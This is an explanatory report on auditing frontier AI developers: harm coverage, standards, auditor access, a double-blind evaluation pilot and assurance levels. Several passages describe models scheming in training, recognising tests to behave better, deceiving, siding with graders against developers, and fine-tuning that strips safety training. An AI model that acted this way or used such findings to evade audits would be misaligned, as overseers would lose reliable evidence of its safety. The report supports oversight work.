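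The Center for Democracy and Technology fears that badly designed assessments could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people". Many of those harms are already common. In testimony to Congress, the consumer group Public Citizen (2025) listed fraud, automated discrimination, workplace surveillance, election deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. Domino and Weedon argue more generally that when people treat risk as a property of the model, they leave the problem to developers and technical experts and neglect questions about victims' rights and remedies.

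A technical test can also miss an everyday harm. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. A measure closer to medical need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm predicted costs well, so an auditor who tested only its accuracy might have passed it.

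Audits leave out some harms because they are hard to measure. New York City requires bias audits of certain hiring tools, but these audits don't have to cover discrimination against disabled people. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that advocates who asked why were told it would be too hard to measure (National Academies, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025). Auditors of frontier developers could easily make the same mistake by favoring whatever they can score.

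The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Kolt thinks lawmakers have a duty to deal with fairness and privacy as well as catastrophes, and Brundage and colleagues' misuse category includes fraud and abuse images. The line between the two kinds of harm is also not very clear. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Expert guesses about unprecedented events deserve caution, but if these are even roughly right, a catastrophe could start in many more areas than the few lawmakers usually name.

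The remaining dispute is mostly about where to send scarce auditors. An auditor at a frontier developer can check the biological safeguards once for every customer, but can't check how each hospital or employer uses the model. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, published by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists failures of human oversight and harms from how organisations integrate AI among the problems that a focus on models could miss. For these problems, including the health algorithm, it makes more sense to audit the hospital or employer.

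That argument doesn't justify leaving out emotional dependence and self-harm. The developer often runs the chatbot itself, decides how it talks to people and holds the conversation records. An auditor already checking the biological safeguards could examine those records too.

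## The standards companies are audited against

An auditor needs a standard as well as evidence to judge whether a company has done anything wrong. Suppose an auditor finds that an engineer loosened a safety filter and nobody repeated the tests. If the company's safety framework requires new tests after every change, the company has breached it. If the framework requires them only after "major" changes, the auditor has to decide whether this change was major. If the framework doesn't cover filters, the auditor may have nothing to report, even though most experts would call the change careless.

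### Four kinds of criteria

Auditors could take their criteria from the company's own safety framework, the law, technical standards, or experts' judgement of best practice. The choice matters most when the company's framework is weak and the company fully follows it, because it would pass an audit against that framework but might fail one based on other criteria.

A company's framework might contain only one promise about biological weapons, that staff will run a biology test before each major release and a senior manager will consider the result. The company would keep this promise in full even if the staff wrote twenty easy multiple-choice questions, the model got nineteen right, and the company released the model after the manager glanced at the score on the morning of the launch.

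| Criteria | Who writes them | What a clean report means | Result for this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own safety framework | The company | It did what it promised | Clean |
| Statutory duties | Legislators and regulators | It did what the law requires | Depends on how much the law leaves to the company |
| Technical standards | Standards bodies | It meets the standard's requirements | Probably clean, if the standard covers only management procedures |
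| Expert judgement | The auditor or a panel of experts | Competent people think its practices are good enough | Not clean |

A company's own safety framework is the easiest standard to start with, because it already exists. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 companies that had published one by May 2025. But an audit against a company's own framework can penalize it for making stricter commitments. A company that broke one of fifty demanding commitments would get a worse report than a company that kept all twenty of its easy ones.

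A company can't rewrite a statute, and breaking one can lead to penalties. However, legislators who don't know what good practice looks like tend to let the companies decide. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 relies on frontier developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Illinois, whose audit law uses a test of "substantial compliance", also requires developers to write frameworks. Such laws can specify which topics a framework must cover, but a company could still cover each topic badly.

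The advantage of technical standards is that they are the same for every company. Expert judgement is the most likely of the four to reveal that a company's questions are too easy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set criteria as well as choose their own tests. They also want auditors to protect the criteria against gaming, since a company that knows the exact questions can prepare its model for them. The drawback of expert judgement is that experts disagree, and a company might reasonably complain that it couldn't know beforehand what it had to do.

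An auditor can use several kinds of criteria in one audit, as long as the report gives a separate conclusion for each. For example, the auditor might find that the company followed its framework but that the framework is poor. Reporting only that the company passed would not be useful, because readers couldn't tell which criteria it had met.

### Compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues similarly distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its safety framework, while in an adequacy review, they check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. The company with the easy questions would pass the compliance review and fail the adequacy review.

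The paper discusses voluntary compliance reviews, which Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had already committed to commissioning. It argues for them partly on the grounds of deterrence, citing Neidermeyer and Neidermeyer (2005), who found that employees tend to do better when they expect an audit. This is some evidence that audits change behaviour in advance, although nobody has shown it for AI developers.

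Vague promises are a serious obstacle to auditing. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative". Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it "may" ask outside experts for input before final decisions, which it would comply with whether or not it asked them. Homewood and colleagues recommend if-then commitments instead, in which a company specifies the conditions under which it must consult someone.

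They describe three ways for a reviewer to turn a framework into something checkable:

- **Grade each promise as written.** This is cheap and easy for outsiders to follow. But if the promise is to seek external feedback on a report about the model's capabilities, one email to a friendly professor might count.
- **Turn the promises into controls**, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. One example in the paper concerns the safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough. To keep it accurate after release, the company assigns two people to monitor it, reviews its analysis of threats every quarter, and holds a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls.
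- **Grade the maturity of the company's processes** on a five-level scale. Take a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level one the company does little or no forecasting. At level three, often the target, it forecasts consistently and managers use the results. At level five it consistently performs as well as the best human forecasters.

Controls and maturity scales help a lot when a standard is vague but much less when it is weak, because the company, or a firm it hires, would write them before the review. A company whose biology test has easy questions could list "biology test completed" as a control and tick it every time.

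The paper's suggestions range from "minimalist" to "comprehensive". In the minimalist version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads high-level sources such as organisation charts and board minutes, grades the framework as written, and the company announces that a review took place. The public would learn almost nothing from the announcement. In the comprehensive version, the accountants bring in domain experts and test a detailed set of controls every 12 months, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

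### Process and outcome

Most of the controls above are process criteria, which concern what people at the company did, such as whether someone ran the test and whether someone else reviewed it. An outcome criterion sets a limit on the risk itself.

For the biology test, a process criterion might be that two outside biologists approved the questions. An auditor can check this by reading emails and phoning the biologists. An outcome criterion might be that the model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people by less than one in a million, which nobody knows how to check.

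Companies can use a substitute, such as a maximum score on a test, but its usefulness depends on how closely the score tracks the danger. Researchers distinguish two problems. A test lacks construct validity if it doesn't measure the ability it claims to measure. For example, a multiple-choice quiz about viruses may mostly measure memory. A test lacks ecological validity if its results don't carry over to real conditions. A model might give perfect written instructions that a novice in a real laboratory still can't follow, or it might do badly on the quiz but be very helpful to someone who can ask it follow-up questions for a month.

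NIST, the US standards agency, adds that assessors need a baseline for comparison when AI assists people with a task, and that baselines are hard to standardise because AI systems do tasks differently from humans. In the biological case, the auditor would need to know how far a novice gets with textbooks and a search engine. The Frontier Model Forum also says that there are no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, so assessors design their tests differently. Two auditors could therefore apply the same maximum score and reach opposite conclusions.

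Even a perfect measurement of risk would not settle how much risk is acceptable. NIST's guidance on AI risk deliberately leaves that choice to each organisation. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have released. This has some logic, since holding a model back achieves less if an equally dangerous one is already available. But it means that the limit an auditor checks against can change whenever a competitor releases a model. One reckless release could loosen the limits at several other companies without anyone having decided that the extra risk was acceptable.

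For now, auditors will probably rely on process criteria for the worst risks, despite the danger of box-ticking. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a rubric for grading both the maturity of the process at each stage of an AI system's life and the quality of the results. Using it would expose a company that has good paperwork but bad results, as long as someone can define a bad result.

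### The standards that exist

The best-known American document is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These roughly correspond to assigning responsibility for risks, identifying them, assessing them and acting on them. The framework is voluntary, and NIST wrote it for organisations of every size and sector, so it gives an auditor of a frontier developer useful categories but no threshold for passing.

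In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, the Transparency Coalition calls NIST's framework the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk, and reports that state lawmakers use it as a baseline. NIST is now revising it. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes won't help auditors assess biological safeguards. Separately, NIST released a concept note in April 2026 for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure.

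The main international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Unlike NIST's framework, it can be used for certification. CEPA, a think tank, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certified companies.

When Anthropic got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, it described the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. That claim is about Anthropic's process. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard doesn't mandate specific AI controls, and CEPA points out that a certificate doesn't guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude. A bank should still prefer a certified supplier to one with no procedures, but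 the certificate can't help it choose between the six companies on CEPA's list, because they all have one.

In Europe, the official standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act, mostly for high-risk uses such as hiring. For frontier models, the EU relies on its code of practice. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are pushing for industry-led EU safety standards for these models, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

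### The talks on an industry standards body

The same two companies are also working with OpenAI on a standards body in the United States. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, publicly proposed a US-led body on 14 July 2026, according to JRJ's Chinese-language report *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly advance an AI safety standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

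Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Li Jia's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic advance an AI safety organisation*, also in Chinese, gives the fullest account of its planned work. The body would turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into standards, write rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and set qualifications for auditors. The working group hadn't agreed on whether the body should also test models itself.

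The companies modeled their proposed standards body on FINRA, the industry-run organization that regulates US brokerage firms. But FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most brokers who deal with the public have to join. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the proposed body would have. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Li reports that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

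A shared standard would be better than letting each company set its own. Each of the three companies also has a reason to object if another proposes a standard that only looks demanding. But all three would gain from rules that cost them little and newcomers a lot, and Li reports that some people in the industry fear this, especially for developers of open models. Meta and many open-model developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Without members who disagree with the founders, or a regulator who can reject a weak standard, it is hard to see what would stop the three from making their current practices the standard.

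### The comparison with accounting

People who propose AI audits often point to accounting firms. The Transparency Coalition, for instance, expects AI auditors to act like them. Unlike AI auditors, though, accountants have common rules to audit against. In the United States, the securities laws of the 1930s required audits of companies that sell shares to the public and gave a federal regulator power over how those companies present their accounts. Private bodies then wrote most of the detailed rules under the regulator's supervision. When auditors approve a company's accounts today, they confirm that the accounts follow those rules, so investors can compare the profits of companies with different auditors.

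When AI developers are audited against their own frameworks, the results are hard to compare across companies, even if the auditors do excellent work. Investors would have the same problem with financial audits if each company defined "profit" for itself and the auditor only checked the arithmetic.

The comparison also shows why common rules for AI may take a while. Accountants could build on centuries of bookkeeping, and they measure nearly everything in money. They have to estimate some things, such as how many customers will never pay, but the following year's payments usually show whether the estimate was any good. An estimate of the risk of a catastrophe may never be corrected this way.

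### The risk of fixing standards too early

Common rules can also be set too early. Singer and colleagues write that policymakers who respond to AI prematurely may entrench ineffective policies, while those who wait may leave society vulnerable to serious risks. If a rule in early 2023 had required every developer to put a fixed list of questions to its chatbot, the test would have missed the dangers of agents that can break into computer systems. Companies might still be paying for that test and passing audits based on it.

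NIST's framework is a mild example of the problem, because a voluntary document does limited harm when it goes out of date. NIST published it when ChatGPT was two months old and called it a living document, but still hasn't replaced version 1.0 almost four years later. If legislators had copied the framework's details into a statute, they would have had to amend the law to update them.

California's SB 53 is one response to the dilemma. It lets companies choose their methods for now while the state collects evidence for later rules. This avoids locking in a bad test, but it leaves the company with the twenty easy questions largely free to carry on. ARI, an American advocacy group, would move faster. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) calls for binding federal standards for each developer's framework, with government and industry revising the standards in cycles. ARI's *The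 Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that independent assurance should confirm both that developers follow the standards and that the standards work. If auditors reported which rules had become useless, the next revision could drop them.

The objection seems strong against detailed tests but much weaker against general duties. A duty to test for biological risks before release, keep the raw results and have outsiders review the method is unlikely to become obsolete soon. The choice of test could go in a separate document that experts update every few months. But a company can satisfy a general duty to test by asking its model twenty easy questions, so much would depend on who writes the document and how quickly they can change it.

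## The access auditors need

An auditor can't find out that a company's biology test consists of twenty easy questions unless the company hands over the questions. The company also holds most of the other evidence and can refuse to share it unless a law or contract requires it to.

In the early 2020s, outsiders who tested the leading models could usually do little more than type in questions and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits also need white-box access, which lets auditors examine and experiment with the inside of the model, and outside-the-box access, which gives them the documents, data and test results that show how the company built the model and uses it. They worried that black-box testing would become the norm simply because it came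 first. Google seemed content with black-box testing. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

Access has improved a little since then. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent evaluators had more time and could read the model's written reasoning. But it still describes access as inconsistent, with evaluators getting days rather than weeks.

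### From answers to weights

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. With black-box access, the auditor asks the model for help and reads the replies. The company could extend this access by switching off the filters, providing a version that doesn't refuse, or showing the model's reasoning, which helps the auditor tell whether the model lacks the information or is withholding it.

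The company could also show auditors the model's word probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. Suppose a model produces a particular dangerous sentence once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the sentence at least once (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). An auditor who sees the probabilities can calculate the 1-in-10,000 rate directly by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's successive tokens. But this only works for sentences the auditor thinks of, and a model can phrase the same dangerous content in many ways.

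Activations are the numbers a model computes in its internal layers between receiving a question and answering it. An auditor can train a small program, called a probe, to look for patterns in them. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects a model panders to its users' politics. Sample conversations can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. If a probe couldn't predict from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both alike. Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are still imperfect.

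An auditor with full use of the weights can also calculate how to alter a question to push the model towards a forbidden answer, which works better than guessing. It can fine-tune the model too, which means training it further on chosen examples. Researchers have found that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training almost entirely, so fine-tuning gives the auditor an idea of what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

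Outsiders can get some of these benefits without the company's help. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using white-box access to open models, then tried them on the closed ones. But an auditor who relies on this method will miss weaknesses that the open models don't share.

People call partial access between black-box and white-box "grey-box" access, but they disagree on what it includes. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count most of it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to logs and instructions without any view inside the model. An audit report would be clearer if it just listed what the auditor could do.

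### Records, people and time

Auditors with access to training data can see what a model might have learned, including things the company didn't want it to learn. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found child-abuse material others had overlooked.

Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that auditors should examine the training process as well. It worries that a model might start scheming partway through training, and that further training might then hide the behaviour without removing it. An auditor who tests only the finished model would miss this. Apollo wants outsiders to test intermediate versions, read the training data and check how the developer responded to warning signs. It has itself tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. MINT Research reports that in one scenario about breaking promises, a late version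 sided with whoever was grading it, against the developer's preferences, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much this can matter. OpenAI's own analysis found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible. But the scope that OpenAI had agreed with the outside investigators excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

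Logs of what a deployed system did are especially useful after an incident. A business that uses another company's model often has its own logs, including records of which tools an AI agent used. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* notes that an outside regulator typically starts with only black-box access and needs the model's owner to cooperate for deeper access.

Some documents let an auditor check much more than others. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. That was better than nothing, but METR couldn't verify it. With the full test reports and transcripts, an auditor could work out whether a model scored low because it lacked an ability or because the company hadn't tried hard enough to bring it out.

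Staff can answer questions the documents don't cover, and they can save the auditor a lot of work. Fine-tuning a large model, for instance, takes code and settings that developers may spend weeks or months getting right.

Auditors also need enough time to use this access. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about one week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and can't rerun the ones that fail. Longer audits cause delay, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime and end up releasing something different from what the auditor tested.

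The auditor also needs permission to send enough queries, and enough computing power to run tests and analyse the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend generous query limits even for the lightest audits.

### What behaviour can't show

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls black-box testing the minimum for an informative audit and points out some of its advantages. It works on any kind of model, and the results describe what the system does. An auditor who studied only the activations might learn a lot about the model's internal workings but very little about what customers see.

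This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say. Their main complaint is that querying a model can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input.

The problem gets worse if a model can recognise a test. Apollo raised the possibility that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception partly because it recognised that it was being evaluated. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to be safe, or to be unsafe but behave well whenever it recognises a test. If the model would pass in either case, a pass leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, and a thousand more questions of the same kind won't change them. The auditor has to make the test harder to recognise or find other evidence, perhaps in the activations or the training records.

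Some experimental evidence suggests that access beyond queries helps auditors. In 2025, Marks and co-authors ran an "auditing game" in which researchers investigated a language model with a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. Because the first team had both the weights and the data, the comparison can't show which mattered more. Goyal and colleagues also mention a weaker result, in which white-box probes for deception did only slightly better than black-box ones.

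### Measuring the value of access

Goyal and colleagues then tried to measure how much access is worth compared with queries and computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one auditing task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it got, and its size, which stood in for computing power. For each combination, they trained the probe with 64 different random seeds.

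| | Estimating unfairness | Catching swapped answers | Catching lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Least access | The prediction | The prediction | The text of the reply |
| Further access | Raw score, then three hidden layers | Raw score, then three hidden layers | Word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
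| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 to 3,000 conversations with each language model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 70% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap is 0.15. With reasonably large probes, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while extra access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little need to know how the model produced them.

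In the second task, the auditor asked about one input, and the developer secretly reported the model's response to a different one. For example, the auditor might ask about an applicant the model would reject, and the developer might send back the model's approval of a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitutes to be hard to spot.

They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the predictions stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries, because "approved" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one 0.05, probably because the first layer is closest to the input and keeps traces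 of the real applicant that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

These gains raised the average only to about 0.69, so even a probe with full access made many mistakes. But the auditor without access could not succeed, no matter how many queries it made.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used conversations in which language models were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model instructed to deceive gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise got right. Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer. Making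 the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

Using the text alone, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule based on experience with Gemma might not give auditors enough access to Mistral.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, where a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data often made this worse, and more access sometimes did too, presumably because the probes had learned the details of one kind of lie. This is a problem for auditors who hope to use activations to catch a model that recognises tests, since they probably won't have examples of the exact deception they're looking for.

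### Limits of the simulations

These numbers probably don't apply directly to a frontier developer. The classifiers took five inputs and had 56 neurons in their hidden layers, and their data was artificial. The language models were much more realistic, but Goyal and colleagues tested them on only one task, using conversations from a benchmark.

The simulated auditors also had help that real ones lack. In the first two tasks, they practised on more than a thousand models for which the researchers already knew the right answer, whereas a real auditor might have one model and no known answers. The cheating developer was also rather unsophisticated, because it swapped the input but reported the resulting activations faithfully. A real cheat might fake the activations too, although Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers would be harder than faking one answer.

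Some charts show the best of the 64 runs, chosen by their results on the test data, so the probes look better than an auditor should expect. But a cleverer method might learn more from the same access. The experiments didn't cover access to weights, training data, documents or staff.

The general pattern seems more trustworthy than the numbers because it has a simple explanation. An auditor measuring a fairness gap could reasonably accept more queries instead of a look inside the model, but an auditor who has to consider that the company might be cheating shouldn't.

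### Why companies object

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Their training methods are trade secrets, and even the word probabilities a model outputs can reveal details of its design, such as the size of its internal layers. Training data and logs may contain personal information, and Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law restricts access to some datasets. Export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain material. The worst risk of giving access is probably theft of the model's weights. Supervising auditors also takes time from staff who may already be busy with a launch.

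A company can reduce most of these risks with ordinary precautions. It can let auditors run their analyses through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers, though Casper and colleagues warn that a badly designed interface could leak enough for someone to reconstruct the weights. It can also invite auditors to work on site, as countries do with international nuclear inspectors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* suggests a "clean room", where reviewers use monitored computers with no clipboard, external drives or screen capture. For the most sensitive material, they would have to come to a secure room at headquarters.

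Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, since AI companies constantly recruit each other's researchers. This seems right for know-how, but it is less reassuring about model weights, because every extra person with access is another target for a thief.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold a refusal of access against a company unless it has a good reason, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company with something to hide would do best to refuse.

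### The double-blind pilot

Auditors also have secrets to protect, because their test questions lose much of their value once a developer has seen them. But an auditor who tests a model through the company's interface has to send the company the questions. The alternative is for the company to send the auditor the model's weights, which hardly ever happens.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind, AVERI and several partners announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the evaluator couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluator's questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI tested the model on unreleased questions from MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

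The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. First, Google and AVERI both approve the code that will run there. The hardware then produces evidence that the enclave is running that code and nothing else. Google sends in the model's encrypted weights, and AVERI sends in encrypted questions. The model answers the questions, and only AVERI can decrypt the answers and grade them.

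The code may also contain trade secrets, but AVERI shouldn't approve code that might copy its questions. The partners solved this by letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only pre-approved functions that have no connection to the network. AVERI can then approve code it can't read, because that code can't send the questions anywhere.

The pilot didn't fully achieve this. According to MINT Research's summary of the technical report, adapting all of Google's code was too much work, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody had inspected or restricted in this way. Google's own services also sign and check the evidence that the enclave is running the right code. Someone who thinks Google might cheat would therefore still have to trust it to some extent.

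The 2026 pilot was still a big step up from the first attempt because it protected real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the earlier trial, held in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which used only public material, including the old GPT-2 model. But the pilot's model, Flash-Lite, was the fastest and cheapest in a family that Google had released the year before, and it fitted on a single chip. Larger models need clusters of chips, which the partners plan to try next. They put the extra computing cost at under 5% and say most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review.

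AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. AVERI saw only the model's answers, which is black-box access with better protection for the questions. The pilot didn't try it, but in principle an enclave could run an auditor's probe on the model's activations and release only the result. That would give auditors some of the deeper access they want while addressing the companies' fear of theft.

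## How much confidence an audit gives, and for how long

Two auditors could examine the same developer and both report no serious problems, even if one spent three weeks questioning a model and the other spent a year reading internal logs. A customer who sees only the conclusions can't tell the reports apart. Accountants deal with this by requiring auditors to state how much assurance they are giving.

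### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants can offer two levels of assurance on subjects other than past financial results, such as a company's compliance with a law. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), reasonable assurance requires the auditor to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance leaves a greater risk but must still raise readers' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential.

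Suppose a developer says it tested all 40 of last year's model updates for biological risks. To give reasonable assurance, an auditor might check the records of 25 updates and rerun some of the tests. To give limited assurance, it might interview the safety manager and check the records of five updates.

The auditor must also word the two conclusions differently. With reasonable assurance, it can write that in its opinion the company tested its updates. With limited assurance, it can write only that nothing has come to its attention to suggest otherwise, and it must warn readers that the assurance is "substantially lower". The limited-assurance wording is accurate but easy to misread, because an auditor who checked very little could also say that nothing came to its attention.

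Limited assurance ranges from barely useful to just short of reasonable assurance, so the standard also requires a summary of the work. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains that the risk of a wrong conclusion never falls to zero.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) extend this idea to frontier developers. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the company. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The costs below are very uncertain, and the feasibility estimates date from January 2026.

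| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company says about itself | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That its samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026, with investment in methods and in protecting secrets |
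| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has a way to cheat that expert designers of the checks don't know about | Possibly late 2027 |

The differences are easier to see in a case like the earlier one, where an engineer loosened a safety filter and nobody repeated the tests.

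At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system by running private tests on several versions of the model, trying a limited number of attacks, reading the documents it receives and interviewing a few key people. If the company states in writing that staff retest its filter after every change, the auditor will probably accept this. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and might conclude that it saw no evidence in three weeks that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. According to Kahn, this level resembles the outside testing that AI labs already use.

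An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, removes the safeguards to see what the model can do without them, and checks that customers get the model that was tested. It also compares release records with what staff in several departments say. The auditor would catch the loosened filter if that change was in its sample, and could confirm, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. It can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss a secret training run or a well-organised fraud.

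At AAL-3, several auditors can examine any system or decision, and they follow major ones as they happen. They would probably see the filter change soon after the engineer made it. They also account for the company's computing power, so they could conclude that it hasn't hidden any training run above an agreed size. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think someone who expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

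AAL-4 is for readers who need assurance even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. The auditors assume that an engineer who altered a filter may also have altered the change log. They use logs that reveal tampering, take apart samples of the hardware, make surprise inspections and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Several teams work independently, so deceiving one isn't enough. The idea comes partly from arms control, and it could be used to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

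Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, perhaps those that released a model within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. The table's dates for these two levels depended on large investments beginning soon. Starting with the lower levels seems sensible, but it means that the audits available in the near term all assume a basically honest company, so they are least reliable when a company has the most to gain from lying.

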